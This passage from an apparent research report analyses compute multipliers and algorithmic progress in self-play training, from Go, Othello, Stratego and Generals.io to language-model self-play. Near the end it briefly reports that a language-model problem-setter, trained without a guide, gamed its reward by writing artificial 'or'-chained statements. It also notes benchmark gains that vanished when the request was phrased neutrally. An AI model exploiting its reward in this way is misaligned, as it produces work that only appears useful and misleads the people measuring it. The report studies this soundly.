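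g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value that the search found and σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the program would simply play its random draw. Adding the term can make it switch to another candidate only if that candidate has a higher value. The choice is therefore at least as good on average as the network's own play, provided that the values are correct. In the example, the third move is among two candidates 49% of the time, so the program gets between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how much weight σ gives to the values.

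When there are more simulations than candidates, the program eliminates candidates in rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations each, spread equally over the remaining candidates, and drops the weaker half after each round.

The training target has to change too, because visit counts contain almost no information after two simulations. The Gumbel version raises the probability of moves that the search found better than the position's average and lowers the probability of worse ones. It treats unsearched moves as average.

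Danihelka and colleagues tested the method mainly with MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of moves instead of using the game's rules in its search. They trained programs on a 9 × 9 Go board with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then evaluated each one playing with 800. Standard MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. Each result averages only two runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

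At 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version's advantage had largely disappeared. Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on the full Go board, and in chess the Gumbel version of AlphaZero performed about as well as the original. How much this algorithmic change helps therefore depends strongly on the amount of search, which is part of self-play volume. At 400 simulations, the compute multiplier is close to 1. At 16 or fewer, no finite multiplier can be calculated from these runs, because standard MuZero never reached the strength of the Gumbel version.

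### Equal games or equal training time

Training with two simulations per move saves compute only if the program does not need far more games. In *MiniZero*, Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero, MuZero and their Gumbel versions in 9 × 9 Go and Othello. They trained AlphaZero and MuZero with 200 simulations per move and the Gumbel versions with 2 or 16. Each program played 600,000 games in training, and they rated all the programs with 400 simulations per move.

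With equal numbers of games, the programs trained with 200 simulations were the strongest in both games. Among the Gumbel versions, more search did not always help: in Othello, 2 simulations did as well as 16 or slightly better. For Othello, Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with equal training time, about 32 hours for each program:

| | AlphaZero, 200 simulations | Gumbel AlphaZero, 16 simulations | Gumbel AlphaZero, 2 simulations |
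|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 2,000 games and 200 network updates | 379 seconds | 41 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Games in equal time | 0.6 million | 5.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Total simulations, relative to AlphaZero | 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Strength after equal games | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Strength after equal time | Reference | Slightly lower | About the same |

After equal time, the version with two simulations was about as strong as AlphaZero, which used 200. It had played 16 times as many games and made 16 times as many network updates, but had run only a sixth as many simulations in total, assuming that games were equally long. A comparison after equal numbers of games would instead favor 200 simulations.

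The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gumbel method, because the algorithm and the number of simulations changed together. Wu and colleagues did not train a Gumbel version with 200 simulations because Danihelka and colleagues had already found little difference at that number. The algorithms' relative strength also depended on the game. AlphaZero and MuZero were about equally strong in Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. A single Othello move can change large parts of the board, which may be hard for MuZero's learned model to predict.

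The timing of the search also mattered. Wu and colleagues increased the number of simulations per move from 2 to 200 over training, keeping the same total as a constant 16. In both board games, programs with this schedule were weaker than those with 16 simulations for the first 90% of training and stronger by the end, so an experiment stopped earlier would have favored the constant number. In Othello, the Gumbel version of AlphaZero gained 276 Elo points in the last sixth of the run. This fits Farahmand and colleagues' conclusion that a limited budget is more useful in later rounds, when the value estimates behind the search are better. The schedule was less useful in single-player Atari games, where it beat the constant number in only 25 of 57.

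Wu and colleagues also ablated the value that the search assigns to a move before its first visit. A common choice is zero, which makes untried moves look attractive in a losing position and poor in a winning one. MiniZero instead adds up the values of the moves already visited and divides by one more than their number. If three moves have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an untried move starts at 1.5/4, or about 0.38. This made AlphaZero clearly stronger in 9 × 9 Go but not in Othello. Two programs called AlphaZero can therefore differ in strength because of a choice that few descriptions of the algorithm mention.

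### Ablations in a game with hidden information

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's general. Unlike players of Go, chess and Othello, they see only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for this game without search or human games (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent, a Transformer network, played against its current self and learned from wins and losses using a policy gradient method that is related to the one in the 2016 AlphaGo but more stable. Because an untrained player almost never finds a distant general, training began with the two generals only a few steps apart.

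After seven days of training on four GPUs, Straka and colleagues' agent beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier agent that had learned from human replays, received extra rewards and trained against a population of opponents. The new agent used none of these, but its network and amount of training also differed, so the match does not measure the value of human data. Straka and colleagues tested several other parts of their method separately.

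Straka and colleagues tested training on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the moves, with five 24-hour runs for each setting. After each batch of games, the program calculates how much better or worse each move turned out than the network had predicted. In positions that are already decided, the difference is close to zero and the network learns little from the move. The final agent therefore trained only on the quarter of the moves with the largest differences.

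After equal training time, the filtered versions were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of the unfiltered one, but after the same number of games there was no clear difference. Filtering shortens each round of training, so the version that kept a quarter of the moves completed 9,448 rounds in a day instead of 4,437. This algorithmic change therefore works mainly by increasing self-play volume, as AlphaZero's removal of the win test did in the ELF OpenGo experiment.

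The repeated runs also show that a single run can be misleading. Each run started from a random seed, a number that determines its initial weights and other random choices. For the five seeds, keeping a quarter of the moves changed the final rating by +384, −127, +203, +384 and +370 points compared with keeping all of them. A team that tried only the second seed would have rejected the filter. The five unfiltered runs, which differed only in their seeds, ended up to 75 points apart. Wu's KataGo table gives one rating for each removed technique. If training in Go varies as much, the losses of 53 and 74 points could be largely noise, while the losses of 160 points or more are less likely to be.

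Another test left training unchanged and varied only the weights used in play. In three large runs, Straka and colleagues kept a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds and played it against the latest weights. The averaged weights were weaker at first, because after 1,000 rounds the untrained starting weights still made up more than a third of the average. From round 4,000 on, they were stronger at every test, by a mean of 65 Elo points, though the lead had shrunk to 32 points by round 39,000. KataGo also averages its weights, but Wu did not include this in his ablations, so averaging may contribute an unmeasured part of KataGo's strength.

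The advantage of extra rewards faded as well. Straka and colleagues trained four pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent was rewarded only for the result of the game, while the other was also rewarded for having more soldiers and land than its opponent. The extra rewards did not help for the first 1,500 rounds. After 24 hours, the agents that received them led by about 150 Elo points, and after 48 hours by 93. By then, two pairs were level, and the other two still had gaps of 152 and 219 points.

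The final agent learned from wins and losses alone, with about ten times as much play as the agents in this test. Straka and colleagues expect the benefit of extra rewards to shrink further over a run that long, but they did not train a second full-sized agent to check.

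## Compute needed to reach the same strength, across programs

An ablation measures only the changes a team decides to test, whereas a comparison of finished programs at equal strength includes every difference between them, even bugs and code speed. The compute multipliers from such comparisons can therefore be much larger than those from ablations, and they are harder to break down by cause.

### KataGo against ELF OpenGo

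The best-documented case in Go is KataGo's 2019 run, which took 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo ran 2,000 V100s for 13 to 14 days before producing its final network, or about 74 GPU-years, which is 53 times as much. Few comparisons of this kind involve programs trained on the same chip.

GPU time includes time the chips spend waiting, so Wu estimated the self-play computation separately. He counted queries (evaluations of a position by the network) and assumed that the computation per query is proportional to b × c² for a network with b blocks and c filters. A query to KataGo's smallest network (6 blocks, 96 filters) then takes about 4% as much computation as a query to its largest (20 blocks, 256 filters). For KataGo, he added up the actual queries at each size. For ELF OpenGo, he multiplied the average length of its published games by 1,600 simulations per move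 and subtracted 20% because its search can reuse stored evaluations. By this estimate, ELF OpenGo again used about 50 times as much computation as KataGo. The method is crude, but it overstates KataGo's computation in one respect. Wu counted every query as if it were on a full board, although at least half of KataGo's games used smaller ones.

KataGo used less compute than ELF OpenGo partly because it played fewer games. ELF OpenGo had played about 17 million games when it reached its final network, four times KataGo's 4.2 million. The remaining factor of 12 comes from using less compute per game, with fewer simulations per move, smaller networks for the first week and shorter games on the small boards.

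To check that the two programs really were equally strong, Wu played three matches of 400 games on a single V100, using ELF OpenGo's own engine for its side:

| Limit per move | KataGo's wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 simulations each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds each | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds each | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The margins are two standard deviations, so KataGo was ahead in all three matches. ELF OpenGo ran 16,000 simulations per move in the second match, ten times as many as in the first, and the result hardly changed. KataGo's lead therefore doesn't depend on shallow searches or on ignoring the time each program takes. Because KataGo finished slightly stronger, the factor of 50 slightly understates how much less compute it needed to reach equal strength.

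The choice of opponent matters more. Wu made the same estimate for Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also reimplemented DeepMind's method for Go, and found a factor of only about 10. That comparison favours Leela Zero because its final network had 40 blocks, which gave it more computing time than KataGo's in games with equal simulations. Leela Zero also learned partly from games by ELF OpenGo's networks, and Wu did not count the compute used for those networks. Even so, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo seem to have needed considerably different amounts of compute, though both followed much the same published method.

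### What could fill the gap between 9 and 50

Multiplying the gains from KataGo's six ablations gives 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Interactions between the techniques could account for some of it, as could several differences that Wu never ablated. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effects of two of those differences.

Part of KataGo's compute saving over ELF OpenGo came from using small networks early in the run, while ELF OpenGo used a 20-block network throughout. KataGo's ablation runs also started with small networks, so the 9.1-fold saving estimated from them does not include this part. KataGo recorded 23 million positions with its smallest network, 32 million with the second, 85 million with the third and 101 million with the largest. If each recorded position took the same number of network queries, generating all of them with the largest network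 would have taken 1.7 times as much compute. KataGo searched less deeply in its first two days, which lowers the figure a little. The true saving would also be smaller if a large network had needed fewer positions, which is possible.

The other difference is when the ELF OpenGo run stopped. Tian and colleagues thought that half as many batches might have given similar strength, in which case ELF OpenGo would have needed only about 25 times as much compute as KataGo. Multiplying this factor of 2 by the earlier estimate of 1.7 and the 9.1 from the ablations gives about 31, which leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained. The three numbers are too uncertain for that remainder to mean much, but its small size suggests that no large undiscovered technique is needed to explain the 50-fold difference.

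Ordinary programming could easily account for a factor of that size. According to Jane Street, KataGo's second run, in June 2019, overtook its week-long first run in just over three days and on slightly less hardware, after "major bugfixes and minor optimizations". The second run therefore needed less than half the compute to reach the same strength. Someone who compared only the training compute of the two runs would probably have attributed the difference to algorithmic progress.

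### The estimate for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the equal-performance method to several fields of AI at OpenAI. For Go, they estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to match AlphaGo Zero about a year later. The calculation has two steps. An earlier OpenAI analysis, *AI and Compute*, had put AlphaZero's total training compute at 1/4.4 of AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

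4.4 × 700,000/390,000 ≈ 8

This assumes that compute accumulates evenly over the training steps. It also assumes that both numbers refer to the same version of AlphaGo Zero, which is doubtful. AlphaZero's 2017 run did about 2.1 times as much search as the three-day AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same size, so it used more compute. Only the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which used about 5.5 times as much self-play compute as AlphaZero, comes near the factor of 4.4, but DeepMind measured AlphaZero's strength against the three-day version.

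The estimate therefore appears to combine the compute of the 40-day program with the strength of the three-day one. If the three-day version is used for both, AlphaZero had used about 1.2 times AlphaGo Zero's compute (2.1 × 390/700) when it matched AlphaGo Zero's strength, so the multiplier would be slightly below 1. If the 390,000 steps come from AlphaZero's longer 2018 run, which used nine times as many TPU-hours as the 2017 run, the multiplier could be lower still. A multiplier near 1 also fits what AlphaZero changed, since it mostly simplified AlphaGo Zero's method and stopped using the board's eightfold symmetry.

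Hernandez and Brown caution that the figure describes one research group over a short period, not the progress of a field. They did not attempt the more interesting comparison with AlphaGo Lee because DeepMind had published too little about that program.

### Hardware and software in chess and Go

Computer chess and Go long predate self-play with neural networks, and several researchers have tried to estimate how much of their progress came from faster machines and how much from better programs. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic progress in six domains* (2013) is the best-known attempt. Hernandez and Brown summarise it as finding that gains from algorithms across the six domains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would mean software accounted for between a third and a half of the total.

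For chess and Go, Grace took estimates from the literature of how many Elo points a doubling of hardware speed adds, multiplied them by the number of doublings, and credited the remaining improvement to software. Suppose programs gained 1,000 points while hardware speed doubled six times. At 60 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 360 points and software for 640. At 100 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 600 and software for 400. The gain per doubling can vary widely. In the 2016 AlphaGo tests, doubling the GPUs added between 16 and 557 points, depending on the starting configuration. Grace also advised readers to treat the estimates as optimistic, partly because fields with good measures of progress are likely to progress quickly.

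In the study that Fogelson and colleagues cite, Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that the ratings of historical programs rose with the logarithm of compute. Fitting ratings to compute alone tends to overstate the contribution of hardware, because it also attributes to compute any gains from algorithms that improved steadily as machines got faster. Grace's method tends to overstate the contribution of software, because it counts any gains missed by the hardware estimate as software gains.

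Running old and new programs on the same machine avoids both problems. Robert Bixby did this for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation with many industrial uses. He timed successive releases of commercial solvers on 1,892 problems, all on the same hardware, and found that their speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. Over that period the solvers became several hundred thousand times faster, while hardware improved by a factor of about 1,500. Bixby headed a company that sold one of the solvers, and he designed the benchmark himself, but Hernandez and Brown still consider this an unusually clear measurement.

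In chess or Go, the equivalent test requires running both the old program and the new one on an old machine and a new one. Running the new program on the old machine shows what software alone would have achieved at the time. The gap between the two programs can also be very different on the new machine. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was nearly five times as large on 176 GPUs as on one.

Even the four-player test leaves out the hardware used in training. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues report that one evaluation by AlphaGo's value network came close to the accuracy of averaging many games played out by the policy-gradient network, with 15,000 times less computation. The value network got this accuracy by training on more than 30 million self-play games, so DeepMind had done much of the computation in advance, even though the saving looks like pure software progress in a match. Leaving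 out training hardware hardly matters for older engines with hand-written evaluation rules, but it can hide most of the compute behind programs that learn by self-play.

### Stratego at a five-hundredth of the cost

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways and learns an opposing piece's identity only when it fights one of their own. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned by self-play without search, and claimed that it played at the level of human experts. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, which beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

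| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes, two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, 4 for four days | – |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | Under $8,000 | About 500 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion | 100–200 |

Ataraxos cost less to train than DeepNash both because it needed about 34 times fewer games and because each game cost roughly 15 times less. Newer chips account for part of the lower cost per game, since an H100 does far more work per dollar than the TPUs DeepNash probably used. Sokota and colleagues also wrote a simulator that runs entirely on the GPU and is designed to run about 10 million board updates per second. Neither the chips nor the simulator is an algorithmic change as this report uses the term, so the ratio of games is a better guide than the cost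 ratio to what the new learning method contributed.

Ataraxos's main innovation is in how it limits the size of each network update. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock becomes vulnerable to scissors. Ataraxos adds a penalty that pulls its move probabilities towards random play. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink together during training. Ataraxos also filters its training moves, much as the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues does. The filter made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, unlike the Generals.io filter, clearly increased what the program learned from a given amount of play.

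Search during play, at about 1.26 seconds per move, raised Ataraxos's rating by 123 points, from 2,095 to 2,218. AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 points from search. Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore came from its networks rather than from search.

The cost ratio is less certain than the table suggests. One of DeepNash's developers supplied the type of TPU and the length of training from memory, and the team behind Ataraxos, the cheaper program, made the comparison. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Indirect evidence favours Ataraxos, which won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, while DeepNash won 19 of 28 at the 2023 event. If Ataraxos is the stronger program, it could have matched DeepNash for even less than a five-hundredth of the cost.

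### QZero and Go without search

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero for five months on seven consumer GPUs. QZero started from random play and used no human games. It also used no search in training or play, which makes it an unusual test of how much an AlphaGo-type program's strength depends on MCTS.

QZero has a single network that estimates a value Q for each of the 362 possible moves. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to exp(Q/α), with α = 0.081, so a move whose value is 0.19 higher than another's is ten times as likely. The network learns by comparing its estimate for a move with a target calculated one move later:

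target = r − Σ π(a′) × [Q(s′, a′) − α × log π(a′)]

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, s′ is the position the opponent faces, and π(a′) is the probability of each reply a′. The sum has a minus sign because a good position for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. The term with log π rewards varied play. Information about the result thus travels backwards through the game one move at a time. The network can learn from any stored position, including old ones, and QZero kept the latest 150 million positions.

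This method is difficult to start because a random network learns from its own random estimates. In three attempts, the network ended up giving every move the same value and never recovered. Liu and Wang then made three more attempts, training the network on actual game results first, and all three succeeded.

QZero also used a larger share of its chips for training than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 to train the network, while QZero used one GPU to play and six to train. Because QZero doesn't search, generating games takes so little compute that most of it can go into training.

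Liu and Wang claim "a performance level comparable to that of AlphaGo". QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go server, which they convert to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, and they give AlphaGo without search about 2,200. The 2016 paper does not support that second number:

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, policy network alone | No | 1,517 |
| QZero | No | 2,000–2,100 |
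| AlphaGo, both networks, no rollouts | Yes | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | Yes | 3,140 |

The figure of 2,200 probably comes from the third row, where AlphaGo played without rollouts but still searched. The mistake understates QZero's network, which looks about 500 points stronger than AlphaGo's policy network. But QZero would be about 800 to 900 points behind the complete program on one machine and would score around 1% against it. The claim therefore greatly overstates QZero's strength if readers take "AlphaGo" to mean the program that beat Fan Hui.

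The ratings come from different pools, so the 500 points are only a rough guide. A second comparison also suggests that QZero is stronger. AlphaGo's policy-gradient network, which was stronger than the imitation network, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on the KGS server. That is a lead of about 300 Elo points, which at 230 points per rank puts the network a little above 3 dan. QZero reached 5 dan, but on another server, where ranks may be easier to obtain. QZero also played its best move every time in these games, while AlphaGo's network picked its moves at random according to its probabilities, which weakens play.

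QZero has low hardware requirements, but it trained on seven GPUs for five months. That is 2.9 GPU-years, about twice KataGo's 1.4, although KataGo's GPUs were faster data-centre models. KataGo reached superhuman strength with search, while QZero plays like a strong amateur without it. A fair comparison would test KataGo's networks without search too, or add search to QZero. Liu and Wang leave open whether search or direct learning uses compute more efficiently, and they note that QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it.

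### Failed runs, hindsight and scale

Liu and Wang are unusual in reporting their failures, and their five months include the first two, which they spent adjusting settings. Most published figures cover only the final, successful run. The $8,000 for Ataraxos covers one reinforcement learning run and one run to train the network that predicts hidden pieces, but not the experiments that produced the design. KataGo's figure of 1.4 GPU-years likewise excludes its week-long first run. If one team counts its experiments and another doesn't, the ratio of their figures partly reflects that difference.

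Later teams also start with knowledge that earlier teams had to use compute to gain. The clearest measurement comes from the video game Dota 2. After its Dota program had beaten the world champions, OpenAI retrained it from scratch, using the final version of the network and game from the beginning. Hernandez and Brown report that the rerun reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, two months later. Some of the saving came from a stable game, since the original program had to adapt to rule changes roughly every two weeks for ten months. Most of the rest came from knowing which design to use. KataGo had a similar advantage over ELF OpenGo and DeepMind's programs because it could build on their papers.

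The older system's training length can change a multiplier as much as a real improvement does. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

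Comparisons at equal strength also leave out the algorithmic changes that first make a level of play possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody has run the experiment to measure that saving, which is why they think measured efficiency gains understate algorithmic progress.

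A compute multiplier measured at one strength may not hold at another, as Gundlach and colleagues found with language models. In such cases, part of the apparent improvement in the algorithm comes from making better use of a larger compute budget, so a laboratory with little compute would benefit less.

For Go, the evidence on scale is limited and mixed. Several of KataGo's techniques became more valuable as training went on, which resembles the language-model result. But its advantage over Leela Zero was largest early in training and later settled at a factor of about 10, although bugs had slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's run. The comparison with ELF OpenGo doesn't show how KataGo's advantage changed with scale, because Wu rated only ELF OpenGo's final network. Rating its earlier networks against KataGo's at several levels of strength would show whether the factor of 50 was growing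 or shrinking, and would require no new training if the old networks still exist.

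## Self-play training of language models

AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even random play in Go produces a winner. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so it can neither set a problem nor solve one. Self-play for language models therefore starts with a network already trained to predict an enormous amount of mostly human text. This pretraining takes the place of the human games AlphaGo learned from. All the projects below use it, so researchers can only compare different starting models, vary the amount of self-play and change the algorithm.

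### Setting problems and playing games

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to set programming problems and to solve them. A problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to work out the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training repeats these steps:

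1. The model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a new one that should differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different results when run twice.
3. The model attempts the problem eight times. If it solves a share s of the attempts, it earns 1 − s for having set the problem, or nothing if s is 0 or 1.
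4. As solver, the model earns 1 for an answer that the interpreter confirms, −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for an unreadable one.
5. A policy-gradient update makes the better-rewarded responses more likely.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that it solves in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven. This favours problems that are hard but possible. The main runs lasted 500 steps, with up to 192 new problems per step, or at most 96,000 in total.

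In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one language model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each. The aim was to improve the model's general reasoning, so the main test was eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

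SPIRAL depends on subtracting the average result for each game and role from the reward, because the two roles in a game may not have equal chances of winning. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. When Liu and colleagues removed this subtraction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 steps (the paper gives both figures). Its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%, whereas the complete method raised it from 40% to 47%.

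### The starting model and the source of the problems

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on several models from the Qwen and Llama families, which Alibaba and Meta develop. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, and scores give equal weight to programming and mathematics:

| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on human-made problems |
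|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | – |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the 7B Coder version of Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points more than the best rival of its size, which had learned from 57,000 human-made problems. But that rival started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, while Absolute Zero started from a Coder model, which had received extra training on program code. When both started from the ordinary model, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points less, and it also trailed when both started from Llama. It clearly beat a rival with the same starting model only when both started from the Coder model, and that rival had trained on 22,000 programming problems. Self-made problems can therefore compete with human-made ones, but the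 comparison that Zhao and colleagues emphasise does not separate their effect from that of the starting model.

The last three starting models had almost the same score before self-play, yet they gained 7.0, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Pretraining had evidently given the larger model and the Coder models something that did not raise their benchmark scores until self-play made use of it.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, compared self-play with training on human-written tasks. In the self-play run, an early version of Meta's Code World Model inserted bugs into real software projects and then repaired them, and automatic tests checked the repairs. A second run used the same settings and software but trained the model on human-written bug reports and tests. Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on one benchmark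 of real software problems and by 7.8 on a harder one, and it stayed ahead of the second run throughout training. This is good evidence that self-made tasks can replace human-made ones, although people had written the software into which the model inserted bugs.

In SPIRAL, the gain also depended on the starting model. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation, in which the model learned from 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model:

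| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. But for the two Qwen models, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit may come from practising step-by-step reasoning on games from any source. The last two models had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

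Part of a benchmark gain can also come from learning how to answer the test. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that a 4B model improved over three generations of self-training in two early experiments, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers phrased the request neutrally. A later version of the training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam, so self-training can also produce real gains. Testing SPIRAL's Qwen models with neutral requests would show how much of their 10-point gain remains.

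### Longer runs

Absolute Zero and SPIRAL both had short training runs compared with self-play on board games. In Absolute Zero, the 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 steps on tasks like those they had trained on, while the 3B model levelled off. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to using software tools, also found that a larger model took longer to level off.

Other methods stopped improving or got worse. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model learns to set questions at the limit of another copy's ability, and the two train in turn. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a 4B model's mathematics score rose to 49.1 under R-Zero, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth round. *R-Diverse* proposes a competing method that reached 52.6, so its account of R-Zero needs independent support. *StudyBench* (2026) provides some. It followed five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B for between 8 and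 614 GPU-hours, with R-Zero as the longest run. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline, and the method with the highest plateau did not use the most GPU-hours.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these self-play runs. The goal was to train a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The method, SGS, starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already received large-scale reinforcement learning for Lean. In each round, one copy of the model writes a simpler, related problem for every unproved theorem. A second copy, the solver, makes eight attempts at each theorem and each new problem. A third copy, the guide, scores the new problems from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity.

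The reward for setting a problem is the guide's score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is again the solve rate. The reward is zero for problems that the solver never solves and for the easiest 30%. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts and the guide's score is 0.5, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38.

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out why earlier attempts had levelled off:

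- Without the guide, the problem-setter learned to produce long, artificial statements. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", and they no longer helped with the real theorems.
- Without an unproved theorem to work from, the problem-setter degenerated too.
- When they stopped training the problem-setter, the solver soon exhausted what the fixed supply of problems could teach it.
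- With a learning rule that made the solver's answers too uniform, the problem-setter lost its training signal. If eight attempts are nearly identical, they tend to all succeed or all fail, and neither outcome earns a reward.

More self-play thus helps only while the algorithm keeps the problems useful. In Absolute Zero's shorter run, training the model to set problems mattered less. Without this training, the 7B model's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, whereas training on only one of the three problem types lowered it to 43.3. The 1.4-point drop is small, since one more correct answer on either of the two 30-question competition tests raises the average by about 0.3. Like Bailey and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that a model learned less from a stored collection of problems than from new ones.

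After 200 rounds, SGS had proved more of the theorems than a 671B model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, trained on the theorems as it went, and was credited with every theorem it proved at any point. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison, and SGS passed the estimated limit of that method in fewer than 80 rounds.

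### Ceiling and efficiency

To estimate such a limit, Bailey and colleagues used a method from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. That study, often called ScaleRL after the training recipe it proposes, does not involve self-play. Its models learn from a fixed set of human-made mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues describe the share of correct answers R after training compute C as

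R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the algorithm can raise A, or it can change B or C_mid so that the model approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

The distinction matters because short tests can favour the wrong algorithm. In this made-up example, all three start at 20% and B is 1:

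| Algorithm | Score at 1,000 GPU-hours | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (A = 60%, C_mid = 1,000) | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Faster (A = 60%, C_mid = 500) | 47% | 58% | 60% |
| Higher ceiling (A = 70%, C_mid = 4,000) | 30% | 56% | 68% |

The faster algorithm has a compute multiplier of 2 at every score below 60%. The third algorithm looks worst in a short test, and its multiplier is undefined above 60%.

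Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test such changes, mostly on an 8B model. They measured scores on 1,000 problems kept out of training, fitted the curve to the first part of a run, and checked its prediction against the rest. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. They estimated from three repeated runs that the uncertainty in A was about 0.02.

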